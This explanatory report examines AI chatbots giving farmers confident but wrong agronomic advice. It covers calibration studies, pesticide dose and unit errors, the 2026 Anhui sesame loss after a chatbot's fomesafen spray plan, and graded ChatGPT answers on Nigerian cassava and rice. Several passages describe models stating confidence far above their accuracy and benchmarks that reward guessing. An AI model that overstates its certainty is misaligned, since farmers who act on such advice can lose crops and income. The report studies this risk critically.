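# When AI Models Give Farmers Confident but Wrong Advice

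## How a wrong answer becomes a farm loss

Farmers in many countries now ask language models (AI systems that write text in answer to questions) what to spray, how much fertilizer to buy and what is wrong with a plant. Many of the answers are useful, but others are confident errors, meaning wrong recommendations given without the doubt or conditions the evidence calls for. One such error can destroy a whole crop, as happened to a field of sesame in Anhui, China, in 2026.

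### The decisions and who advises on them

A farmer growing a crop has to decide which variety to plant and when, how much fertilizer to apply and when, whether to irrigate, what to do about weeds, insects and disease, and when to harvest. Walters (2026), in *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, notes that farmers make decisions under uncertainty from weather, markets and biological risks. They commit money before they know how the season will turn out.

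Farmers have usually turned for advice to neighbours, shops that sell seed and pesticide, private agronomists where they can afford one, and extension services. Extension services are public or non-profit bodies that bring agricultural knowledge to farmers, mostly through trained agents. Koo, Devare and King's *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* puts the number of small-scale farmers who depend on these services at 570 million, and lists weak institutions, limited reach and language barriers among the services' problems. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, most countries have one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. An agent who visited five farms every working day would need more than a year to visit 1,500.

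A chatbot answers immediately at any hour, and can take a spoken question in the farmer's own language or a photograph of a sick leaf. According to World Bank figures, services that combine AI with human advice also cut the cost of extension from around $5 per farmer a year to under $1. A chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries.

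Richer farmers also ask AI for advice, though estimates of how many vary. AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026) reports that 75% of farmers and ranchers had at some point used tools like ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations. Farming Portal's *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use* (2026), which covers a survey by the software company Bushel, reports that only 14% of farmers were using AI tools on the farm. Among larger farms using them, a quarter did so for agronomy or yield prediction. Much of the gap is probably because the first figure includes anyone who had ever tried the tools, while the second counts only current users. Far fewer farmers trust AI than have tried it, with just 24% in the MorganMyers survey fully or somewhat trusting its recommendations for their business, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Survey shows farmers split on AI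 use in the fields*.

### Fluent text with no fact behind it

A language model learns from a huge amount of text which words tend to go together. Its developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully. Neither stage gives it a store of checked facts that it must consult before writing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models rarely err on facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, because they learn the pattern, but are more likely to err on facts without one, such as people's birthdays. In May 2025 Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning content that has no support in fact or in the source the model was given. Kalai and colleagues also calculate a minimum rate for these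 errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. They don't think hallucination is inevitable, since a program that answered from a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

A language model can only partly infer a pesticide dose from general patterns in its training text. Similar products have similar doses, so a guessed number will often look reasonable. But the exact figure for one formulation on one crop comes from a registration document, and for a minor crop in a small country, the training text may have included that document once or never.

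Later training should teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but the incentives partly work against this. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess is always better than a blank. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Human raters add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that developers train models on human preferences, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

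### Why a sure tone proves little

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

Chatbots usually don't give farmers a percentage for how confident they are in an answer, so farmers have to judge from the wording. Researchers can ask for a percentage, but it can be a poor guide to accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off charts and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence averaged 97.9, and it got 97.1% of the questions right. Gemini-3.1-Pro was almost equally confident, averaging 97.8, but got only 84.3% right.

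ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through 200 multiple-choice questions. They scored each with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so that lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and honestly puts the chance at 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The paper's headline, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, is thinner: the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, tie at 0.103.

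On very hard problems, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be enormous. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model estimated its average chance of success at 62% and solved 10%. Its estimates still carried some information, because it tended to give higher odds to the problems it went on to solve. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such information gets lost when models put their confidence into words. It reports a signal inside the models that tracks whether an answer is likely to be correct, but the models' stated confidence hardly followed it. Steering the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold, so the fault looks at least partly repairable. The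 figures from charts, quizzes and conjectures don't transfer to spraying advice, where the gap could be smaller or larger.

### From the question to the loss

Take a farmer in central India with grass coming up between his rows. He asks a chatbot what to spray on it.

His question doesn't name the crop, and the right answer depends on it. Haloxyfop is a common selective herbicide that kills grasses. Soybean survives it, but rice does not, because rice is a grass. An extension officer standing in the field would see which crop it was, but a model has only the message, so it needs to ask a clarifying question before it answers. *KrishokTech* (2026) describes a Bengali advisory system that has a fixed rule for this. If a request for treatment doesn't name a crop, the system asks for the crop before it looks anything up. The designers chose a rule because models do not reliably decide for themselves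 when they need to ask.

Besides the crop, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) list variety, growth stage, soil and climate as missing details in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. They found that the right treatment for rice pests differs substantially between Bihar in India and western Kenya, which have different pests and rules. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, warn that an answer can be scientifically sound in one region and disastrous in another.

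The quality of a model's farming advice depends partly on how much context it gets. University of Nebraska-Lincoln researchers entered a plot in a farm management contest and let GPT-4o, a 2024 model, make the crop decisions, giving it soil conditions, weather information and past performance. Walters reports that the plot finished in the top third for yield against experienced producers, though it used irrigation water less efficiently than average. The model struggled when the team had no real-time forecasts, irrigation costs or data on how the field varied from place to place, and the researchers sometimes overrode it. A farmer who types one sentence into a phone gives a model far less information than these researchers did.

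The answer may name the wrong product, or the right one at the wrong dose, or it may be too vague to act on. Singh and colleagues contrast "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. Researchers have since found ways to measure this difference, which they call specificity. Vague answers are less safe than they look, because the farmer still has to choose a dose and may get it from a worse source.

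The farmer reads the answer, perhaps in his second language or through a relative, and goes to a shop to buy the product. The shop may not stock it and may sell him another strength under a similar name. He measures the dose with a bottle cap and sprays. Nobody knows whether the advice was right until the plants respond over the next days or weeks. If it was wrong, he loses the harvest and the money he spent on spray and labour, and he still owes any loan he took out against the harvest.

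A field can die because of a model error, where the advice would have done harm even if followed exactly, or a misreading, where the advice was right but the farmer did something else. Better models help prevent model errors, while preventing misreadings requires answers written with units, containers and farmers' own vocabulary in mind. An investigator can't tell from the field which one occurred without a record of the conversation.

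A model that replies "108 per hectare" and omits the unit has given a correct number but an unusable instruction. Errors can also come from the documents a model is given. Developers often use retrieval, which means looking up documents or database entries and giving them to the model before it answers. India's official table of approved herbicide uses, the Central Insecticides Board & Registration Committee's *Major Uses of Pesticides* (2025), lists the product dose for the weedkiller diuron on maize as 500.30 kg per hectare. The same entry lists 0.8 kg of diuron itself, and the product is 80% diuron, so the product dose should be 1 kg. A model that copied the entry would recommend about 500 times the correct dose.

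### One dose in two units

That table has two columns for dose, and much of the trouble with units comes from confusing them. The first column gives the amount of active ingredient, the chemical in a pesticide that kills the pest. The second gives the amount of product as sold, which also contains solvents and other additives. For haloxyfop on soybean, the first column lists 108–135 and the second lists 1000–1250, with units shown only in the headings. At the low end, a hectare needs 108 grams of active ingredient, which is the amount in 1,000 millilitres of product.

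The amount of product needed is the dose of active ingredient divided by the product's strength. This product contains 108 grams of active ingredient per litre, so a dose of 108 grams takes one litre. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Using application rates given as amounts of active ingredient per acre* does the same calculation for a powder that is 75% active ingredient, where a limit of 6 pounds of active ingredient per acre comes to 8 pounds of powder. *Conversions and Calculations*, a training text for pesticide applicators, warns that the process "can be very confusing".

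The chatbot may correctly answer "108 g of active ingredient per hectare", but a farmer who has a measuring jug and no scales may pour 108 millilitres of product. He would then apply about 12 grams of active ingredient, a ninth of the dose. If he instead mistakes 1,000 millilitres of product for 1,000 grams of active ingredient, he would need more than nine litres of product to reach that amount.

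The product's strength also matters. Imtrade Australia's pesticide label, *Haloxyfop 900 EC* (2015), gives the official instructions for a version with 900 grams of active ingredient per litre, about eight times as strong as the Indian one.

| Product | Poured per hectare | Active ingredient | Share of the 108 g dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, 108 g per litre | 1,000 ml | 108 g | 100% |
| Indian, 108 g per litre | 108 ml | 12 g | 11% |
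| Indian, 108 g per litre | 9,260 ml | 1,000 g | 926% |
| Australian, 900 g per litre | 1,000 ml | 900 g | 833% |
| Australian, 900 g per litre | 108 ml | 97 g | 90% |

The misreading that ruins the job with the Indian product gives a nearly correct volume with the Australian one. The volume that is correct for the Indian product is an eightfold overdose with the Australian concentrate. A model trained on text from both countries can easily give one country's volume for the other country's product, in a sentence that doesn't look odd.

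Confusing units of land area causes the same kind of error. The Government of Saskatchewan warns readers of its crop guide that some of its recommendations are per acre, while product labels are per hectare. A hectare is 2.47 acres, so a farmer who puts a hectare's dose on one acre applies about two and a half times the correct amount.

### Why farm errors are hard to undo

The farmer who sprayed a ninth of the dose will probably see the grass still growing a week or two later. He could spray again at the right strength, but by then the grass is bigger and has been competing with the soybeans. Many products also have to be applied within a short window. A farmer who learns of the mistake 25 days after sowing has missed these three windows from the Indian table: diclosulam on soybean within three days of sowing, fenoxaprop on soybean 15 to 20 days after, and bispyribac in a rice nursery 10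 to 12 days after.

Applying too much herbicide is worse than applying too little, because the farmer can't remove it from the crop. If the crop dies early, there may be time to resow, but the farmer will need new seed and have a shorter growing season. Otherwise, the farmer has to wait for the next season, which is twelve months away in places with only enough rain for one crop a year.

Smallholders often have little savings or insurance to get them through a lost season. The UNDP's *Investing in smallholder farmers means investing in sustainable development* reports that fewer than 20% of smallholders have access to any insurance, and warns that one failed season can turn into years of poverty. The EDF's *Agricultural Insurance and Climate Resilience* found that in many poorer countries, insurance may cover only the loan or the cost of inputs, not the crop's value.

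Even good insurance tends to exclude this kind of loss. American crop insurance is among the most developed in the world, and by law it covers drought, flood and other natural disasters. In *Dicamba Drift*, the USDA Risk Management Agency, which oversees this insurance, classes chemical damage from a producer's own improper application as uninsurable. If a farmer follows a chatbot's advice and kills his crop with the wrong spray, the insurer treats the damage as his own doing.

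### When advice is worth following

Suppose that following right advice gains a farmer G and following wrong advice loses her L, both compared with what she would have done otherwise. If the advice is right with probability p, following it brings her on average

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a spray would save a farmer 100 worth of yield if the advice is right and destroy a crop worth 1,000 if it is wrong. To break even on average, she needs advice that is right about 91% of the time (1,000 / 1,100). A score of 85% would be a good exam mark, but following advice with that accuracy would lose her 65 on average (85 gained, 150 lost). If wrong advice could lose her only 100, the same advice would be well worth taking, because she would break even at 50%.

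Kalai and colleagues arrive at the same formula by considering how to design exams. To make a test-taker answer only when more than t confident, they propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses ten times as many points as a right answer earns, t is 91%, the same threshold as the farmer's. Most benchmarks deduct nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering even when it has little confidence. Developers who tune a model to these benchmarks are preparing it for users who lose nothing from a wrong answer.

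The p in the formula applies to the specific question being asked. A model may be right 95% of the time over all farm questions and far less often on doses for an uncommon crop. L also varies by question. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) includes pesticide dosage, disease misdiagnosis, extreme weather and spending on inputs in its list of high-risk topics. Questions on these topics have a large L. For a family with no savings, losing 1,000 may hurt more than ten times as much as gaining 100 helps. If the loss counts double, the break-even point rises to 95%.

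Poor calibration can lead a farmer to act on advice that loses money on average. To illustrate with Gemini-3.1-Pro's figures from the chart test, a farmer who took the stated 98% at face value would see that it exceeds the 91% threshold and go ahead. At the true rate of 84%, she would lose about 73 on average. This is over-reliance, which means acting on advice without the checking that its real reliability warrants. De Clercq, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can help boost food production*, raised this danger for farmers early by analogy with airline pilots who rely too heavily on autopilot, though they had no farm cases to show at the time.

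She can also check first, by reading the label, calling an officer or spraying one short strip and waiting. Suppose the check costs c and catches every wrong answer. If she would otherwise have followed the advice, the check saves her the expected loss, so it is worth making when

c < (1 − p)L

With p at 95% and L at 1,000, a check is worth up to 50 to her. At 99% it is worth up to 10, which is still enough to justify reading a label. If p is below the break-even point and she would otherwise ignore the advice, a check is worth up to pG, because it lets her use the advice when it is right. At 80% that comes to 80. A check is worth most at the break-even point, where she is least sure whether to follow the advice.

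Real checks miss some wrong answers. If this one catches only a share d of them, the most she should pay to check advice she would have followed falls to d(1 − p)L, or 40 in the 95% example when d is 0.8. An officer who also supplies the right answer is worth more than one who only says the advice is wrong. The cost c has to include delay. A strip that takes ten days to show damage is no help with a herbicide that must go on within three days of sowing. For that product, she needs an answer from the label or a person before she sows.

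## A sesame crop killed by a chatbot's spray plan in Anhui, 2026

In July 2026 Mr Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, sprayed 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame with a mixture that a chatbot had recommended. The seedlings died within a day. The most direct reporting comes from Litchi News, a Chinese outlet whose reporter interviewed Wu and read his conversation with the app. 凤凰网安徽, the Anhui section of the news site Phoenix, carries the full story as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

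### A year of good answers and one bad plan

Wu had started using the app a little over a year earlier. He asked it when to spray and when to fertilize, and found the answers fairly complete. At first he only half believed them, but over time he began to follow them entirely. *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, adds that the advice had repeatedly matched what he saw on the farm.

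That year was evidence in the app's favour, but it was probably weaker than it felt to Wu. If advice on fertilizer timing is a week out, the farmer loses a little yield and probably never learns why, so Wu may have counted some wrong answers as good. Even 100 answers without a single failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. And good answers about fertilizer are weak evidence that the app is reliable on herbicides for an uncommon crop.

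On 10 July, according to 愛傳媒, Wu asked the app how to control weeds in rice, then asked about weeds and insects in sesame, and finally requested a full plan for spraying by drone. The app produced one whose title translates roughly as "complete drone weeding and insect control plan for 100 mu of sesame". It recommended two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Wu mixed all four and sprayed the whole field.

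By the next day the weeds and the sesame were both dying, and Wu told Litchi News that the sesame died faster. When he asked the app why, it identified fomesafen as the cause. *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家, puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan (a little over $20,000), or 1,000 yuan per mu. 愛傳媒 gives the same total as a minimum. Neither outlet explains who made the estimate or how.

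Wu had told the app he was growing sesame, and the plan's title included the word "sesame", so a clarifying question would not have saved the crop. By every account he followed the plan, which makes this a model error rather than a misreading. The reports leave out the doses, so outsiders can't check whether he measured them as instructed. Any measuring mistake probably made little difference, because the technicians who commented on the case objected to using fomesafen across a sesame field at all.

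Chinese soybean growers often combine haloxyfop-P-methyl, for grasses, with fomesafen, for other weeds. The herbicides in Wu's plan therefore look like a soybean recommendation applied to sesame. This is a guess, but it fits how language models go wrong. Far more people have written about weeding soybean than about weeding sesame, and a model that has learned which herbicides tend to appear together could easily recommend the pair for the wrong crop.

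### One interview, retold many times

English-language accounts added two errors, the first of which was in the size of the field. A mu is a fifteenth of a hectare, so the 150 mu field covered 10 hectares, or 24.7 acres. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the area as 150 acres, about six times the actual area. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* gives the right area in its own description, but one of the AI-translated headlines below it gives 150 acres.

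The second error is in the names of the chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese report and printed four names that don't belong to any pesticide. TechSpot repeated them and explained one as flufenacet, which is a real herbicide but not the one Wu used. A farmer trying to avoid Wu's mistake after reading TechSpot's article would have avoided the wrong product. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* is one of the few English versions with recognizable names.

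| Name in the Chinese plan | Correct English name | Garbled English name | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | Haloxyfop-P-methyl | "High-efficiency flupyrimethalin" | Grasses |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | Fomesafen | "Flusulfasulfaether" | Broadleaf weeds |
| 噻虫嗪 | Thiamethoxam | "Thiamethoxazine" | Sap-sucking insects |
| 甲维盐 | Emamectin benzoate | "Methyl salt" | Caterpillars |

Most of these articles seem to retell the Litchi News interview, directly or through one another, so the amount of coverage is not evidence of many witnesses. Some retellings changed the facts. 街巷巡游记's *安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，AI农技建议还能信吗？* (2026), a post labelled as AI-generated, reports that Wu phoned an agricultural hotline after the crop died. In the earlier report, a journalist made the call.

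The case cannot show how often chatbots ruin crops, because nobody has counted how many farmers followed a chatbot's spray plan or how their fields turned out. Press coverage could overstate the rate, since journalists don't write about plans that worked. It could also understate it, since a farmer who loses a tenth of his yield to a poor recommendation may blame the weather and never call a reporter. IT之家 says such incidents are not isolated, but mentions no other farm.

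The case also provides little evidence about any particular model. *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), from 百姓关注, the account of a Guizhou television channel, names the app as Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Litchi News and IT之家 don't name it, and the AI Incident Database notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the product or the model. Without the model's version and the full conversation, researchers can't test whether the same system would repeat the mistake.

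### Why soybean survives fomesafen and sesame does not

Three of the four ingredients were unlikely to have killed the sesame. Thiamethoxam overstimulates the nerves of insects such as aphids, and emamectin benzoate paralyses caterpillars. Both act on the nervous system, which plants don't have. Haloxyfop-P-methyl is a herbicide, but it blocks an enzyme that grasses need to make the fats in their cell membranes. Broadleaf plants such as sesame and soybean have a different form of that enzyme, which the chemical barely affects. Even grasses usually take a week or more to die from it, whereas this field collapsed overnight.

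Fomesafen works much faster. It blocks protoporphyrinogen oxidase, an enzyme plants need to make chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light. The compound this enzyme normally processes builds up and leaks into the rest of the cell, where it turns into another compound that absorbs light. In sunshine this second compound passes its energy to oxygen, and the resulting reactive oxygen makes holes in the cell membranes. The leaf cells lose their contents and the leaf dries out, often within a day or two, and the July sun would have sped this up.

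Soybean takes in the herbicide too, but enzymes in its cells split the fomesafen molecule and attach a sulphur-containing compound to one of the pieces, which makes it harmless. Soybean leaves may still show some bronze speckling after spraying, but the plants normally grow out of it. Sesame can't break the chemical down fast enough to protect itself. Tom's Hardware attributes the damage to sesame being a broadleaf plant, since fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, but that explanation is incomplete because soybean is a broadleaf plant too.

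The spraying method also mattered. A technician told Litchi News that farmers can use fomesafen in some other crops, but only by directing the spray at the weeds, because treating the whole field would kill the crop. Fomesafen moves very little inside a plant after it lands on a leaf, so a worker who holds the nozzle low between the rows, perhaps with a shield around it, can hit the weeds and leave most of the crop unharmed. A drone sprays from above and coats everything under it. IT之家 instead reports the technician as saying that farmers must use directed spraying even in soybean. That looks like a reporting error, since farmers usually spray over the top of soybean.

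Using a drone also removed the accidental safeguard of slow spraying. Someone with a knapsack sprayer covers perhaps a hectare a day, so this field would have taken more than a week, and he would have seen the first rows wither while most of the sesame was still unsprayed. With a drone, Wu could spray all 10 hectares before any symptoms appeared.

Fomesafen also stays in the soil, which makes it harder to replace the lost crop with another. Half of it commonly breaks down in around three months, though this varies a lot with soil and weather. American labels typically require a wait of about four months before sowing wheat, ten before maize and eighteen before many other crops. Four months from 10 July is 10 November, near the end of the time for sowing winter wheat in that part of China. Soybean would have tolerated both herbicides, but mid-July is late to sow it. The wrong herbicide can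 therefore limit what a farmer can sow the next season, and the estimate of 150,000 yuan may not include any resulting loss.

### The warning Wu never noticed

Wu blamed the app, telling Litchi News that this would not have happened if it had added even one line telling him to be careful. The reporter then found a line of small print at the top of the conversation warning that AI output might contain errors and advising users to verify it. Wu said he had never noticed it.

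His complaint has some merit despite the notice. The same line appears above every answer, whether the question is about a harmless fertilizer schedule or a lethal herbicide, so it doesn't help a farmer decide which answers to check. Wu had used the app for over a year with that line on the screen without anything bad happening. The notice also didn't mention fomesafen, the label or anyone he could call. 愛傳媒 asks whether such formulaic wording in an inconspicuous place makes older users understand the risk at all.

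It is harder to know whether a specific warning would have stopped Wu, and a case from the month before gives some reason for doubt. *豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒 高管回应* (张, 2026) reports that a Doubao user photographed mushrooms picked in a housing estate, which Doubao identified as an edible species, and was later poisoned. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, replied that the same answer had warned of a highly poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild. This is the company's account, and one case doesn't prove that warnings fail in general, but it suggests that people may remember the identification and skip the caveat. Wu needed a plan without fomesafen, and a warning attached to the wrong plan would have been a poor substitute.

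The app's customer service gave Litchi News a different explanation. The representative said that the software has no knowledge base of its own and compiles public information from the web, and that the company would look for the page responsible. There may be no such page, because the app could have produced the wrong plan by using accurate pages about soybean herbicides to answer a question about sesame. The representative also admitted, in effect, that nothing in the system checked whether the recommended chemicals were approved for the crop.

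The representative said the company had logged Wu's loss and would pass it on. When 愛傳媒 published its account on 1 August, the company had announced neither findings nor compensation. An anonymous post on 9 August, 本地新探's *安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，损失究竟谁承担？* (2026), claims that neither the company nor the pesticide seller had made a real offer, and that the seller's defence was that it had only supplied what Wu asked for. Nobody has confirmed those details. On 8 September the broadcaster 山西卫视 (Shanxi TV) retold the story in *你需要知道的AI使用风险* (2026) with a reminder to verify anything that affects safety, but did not report a payment. A lawyer quoted by 愛傳媒 thought responsibility could depend on the app's warnings, the seller's explanations and whether Wu had read the label. 黎 (2026) reported in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效* that a Hangzhou court had recently rejected a claim over a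 chatbot's wrong answer about a university because the provider was not at fault.

### What would have caught the mistake

Wu stood to lose about 150,000 yuan, so even if he had believed the plan was 99.9% likely to be right, a check that caught every error would have been worth up to 150 yuan to him. Reading a label or making a phone call costs far less than that.

Chinese pesticide labels list the crops for which the authorities have registered a product. A local dealer told reporters that fomesafen is a soybean herbicide with no approval for sesame, so Wu could have noticed that his crop was missing from the label. But a missing crop can mean that the product would kill it, or only that no company paid for the registration. Manufacturers register few products for minor crops, and farmers who grow them get used to spraying products whose labels don't mention their crop. Sesame might also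 have been missing from the labels of some of the harmless products in Wu's plan. Checking the labels would have given him good reason to stop and ask someone, but he might not have learned from them which of the four products would kill his sesame.

**A trial strip** is an unusually good check for fomesafen because the damage shows so quickly. If Wu had sprayed the full mixture on a tenth of a mu, a strip 2 metres wide and 33 metres long, and waited two sunny days, he would have lost about 100 yuan of sesame and saved the rest. A strip is much less useful for slow-acting products such as haloxyfop-P-methyl, and no trial of a few days can detect residues that harm the next crop.

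Anhui runs a public agricultural advice hotline, 12316. After the crop died, a journalist from the outlet Anhui Shixun called it, and 百姓关注 carried the response. The staff said farmers could ask about pesticide choice, crop disease and fertilizer, and that township technicians could visit their fields. They urged farmers not to treat an algorithm as their only expert. Anhui Shixun advised farmers to have a technician confirm any use of pesticides, herbicides or growth regulators, and to keep records of the advice and products they used in case something goes wrong. The journalist did not test the hotline by reading out Wu's plan, but the staff probably would have caught the error, since the technicians who spoke to the press quickly identified fomesafen as the problem.

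Asking the app a narrower question before spraying, such as whether fomesafen is safe on sesame, might also have worked. The app named fomesafen as the cause afterwards, which suggests that it had access to the relevant information. But by then it had been asked why the sesame died, which strongly hinted that something in the mixture was harmful. Without that hint, it might have said the plan was safe.

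All of these checks require a farmer to suspect a problem, and after a year of good experience Wu didn't. An automatic lookup wouldn't depend on that suspicion. Before showing a plan, the software would search a registration database for the crop paired with each active ingredient. It would find no entry for sesame and fomesafen, and could then remove the product or refer the farmer to a technician. The same concern about minor crops applies, because a strict rule would also block some harmless products, but that seems a small drawback when a herbicide is about to be sprayed on 10 hectares.

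Developers in China were already working on the necessary parts. City University of Hong Kong's *AI for farmers* describes a chatbot project, approved for funding in November 2023, that set out to build a database of all pesticides sold in China. A language model extracts the details from product manuals, and the chatbot searches the database before it answers. AgroSpectrum Asia's *China bets on open-source AI to solve agriculture’s pest and pesticide crisis* (2026) reported in May, six weeks before Wu sprayed, that Nanjing Agricultural University and its partners had released Green Shield, an open-source language model for crop protection with regulatory safeguards. Neither account includes a test on a case like Wu's, and a database compiled by a language model can contain errors. According to its customer service, the app Wu used had no such database.

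## Experts grade ChatGPT on cassava and rice questions

More than two and a half years before Wu sprayed his sesame, agricultural researchers reported that ChatGPT had given Nigerian cassava farmers herbicide advice that would damage their crop. Three months later, another team reported that rice experts in Nigeria preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of local extension agents. Both teams tested models from 2023, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. But the questions those models got wrong, about dates, amounts and locally available products, are similar to those chatbots still got wrong in early 2026.

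### Bad timing in cassava

In *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT could do some of the work of extension agents. According to a later university press release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), they tested versions 3.5 and 4.0. When they asked how to control fall armyworm, a caterpillar that attacks maize, ChatGPT gave ambiguous advice about pesticides. In a second series of questions, from Nigerian cassava farmers, it recommended herbicides but got the timing wrong. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and the release describes the faults but gives no score.

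The release doesn't name the herbicide or the date ChatGPT suggested, but timing matters in cassava. Farmers plant pieces of stem, which usually sprout within two or three weeks. The young plants then take about three months to shade the ground, and weeds can take over in the meantime. Farmers spray some herbicides on the bare soil within a few days of planting to kill weeds as they germinate. Many of these products scorch the shoots if sprayed after the cassava has sprouted. Glyphosate, which kills almost any green plant, is safe for the crop before planting, but farmers who use it later have to shield the cassava from it. A model can therefore recommend a suitable product but the wrong week to spray it, and a farmer who follows that advice could ruin the crop.

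Three of the paper's eight authors described the results more mildly. Koo and colleagues wrote that the answers on cassava weeds were "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful". Some answers recommended materials that smallholders might not be able to afford, and others left out the best practice for each growth stage. Both accounts may describe the same fault, since an answer that omits the growth stage also omits the timing, which could be called either vague or wrong. The release's talk of food crises is harder to justify. A food crisis would require very many farmers to follow the same bad advice in the same season, and the release gives no evidence of this.

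Tzachor's main complaint, quoted in the release, was that nobody oversaw how farmers used these models, checked whether the models suited local conditions or answered for the consequences. The paper proposed an idealized design process that keeps human experts involved. Koo and colleagues describe four parts to the proposal:

- experts in AI and in small-scale farming work together on the advice
- researchers make farm data and local knowledge easy to find and reuse
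- developers design the service around what farmers need
- farmers and extension agents learn what the models can't do

Local data on growth stages could have prevented the cassava error. An agronomist could also have caught it by reviewing the answer before it reached a farmer, a step a later project in Ghana included. Teaching farmers about the limits of language models seems the weakest protection because, like the notice in Wu's app, it doesn't tell them which answers to check.

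### ChatGPT against extension agents on rice

Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024), in *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers' questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, ran a more formal test in Kano State, northern Nigeria. In June 2023 they asked 107 rice farmers what they would like to ask an extension agent. They merged similar questions into a list of 32, which they put to ChatGPT on 10 August 2023. They don't report whether this was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though one answer includes a knowledge cutoff of September 2021.

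Six extension agents answered the same questions on paper, three with extension materials to consult and three without. Four local rice experts then graded all seven answers to each question from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for quality and local relevance. The answers came in random order with no names attached.

ChatGPT averaged 3.8, compared with 3.2 for agents without materials and 3.3 for agents with them. It received the top grade 40% of the time, while the agents received it about 7% of the time. All six agents said afterwards that ChatGPT's answers were better than their own.

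The blinding was probably weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT's answers averaged 335 words and the agents' averaged 10. A grader who saw six short notes and one long answer could easily guess which came from the chatbot. The length may also have raised ChatGPT's grades, since a ten-word note leaves out most of what an agent would tell a farmer in person. The comparison therefore shows that ChatGPT writes better answers than agents do, but not that it gives better advice.

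The averages also don't show how often the answers were bad. ChatGPT gave many more excellent answers than the agents did, but a farmer who relied on it would have received a bad one about as often. Graders rated 18% of its answers poor or very poor, compared with 17% for agents without materials and 12% for agents with them. These differences weren't statistically significant.

The bad answers fell mostly on questions that needed a date or a quantity:

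| Question about irrigated rice in Kano | Agents without materials | Agents with materials | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to control stem borers | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| How to identify the dosage of a herbicide | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| How to manage salinity | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| When to plant direct-seeded rice | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| How much seed to use for transplanted rice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| How to apply fertilizer | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

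For transplanted rice, an agent recommended 35–40 kg of seed per hectare and ChatGPT recommended 80–120 kg. Farmers often use about that much when they sow rice directly in the field, so ChatGPT may have given the figure for the wrong method, much as Wu's app seems to have given a soybean recommendation for sesame. A farmer who followed ChatGPT's advice would buy at least twice the seed he needed.

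For the dry season, ChatGPT suggested planting rice in November or December, while the agent recommended the third week of January to the second week of February. Rice sown on ChatGPT's dates would come up during the coolest part of the year in Kano, when cold nights slow the seedlings. For fertilizer, an agent recommended four 50 kg bags of compound fertilizer and two of urea per hectare. ChatGPT advised a soil test and explained when to apply each portion, but its summarized answer contains no quantities.

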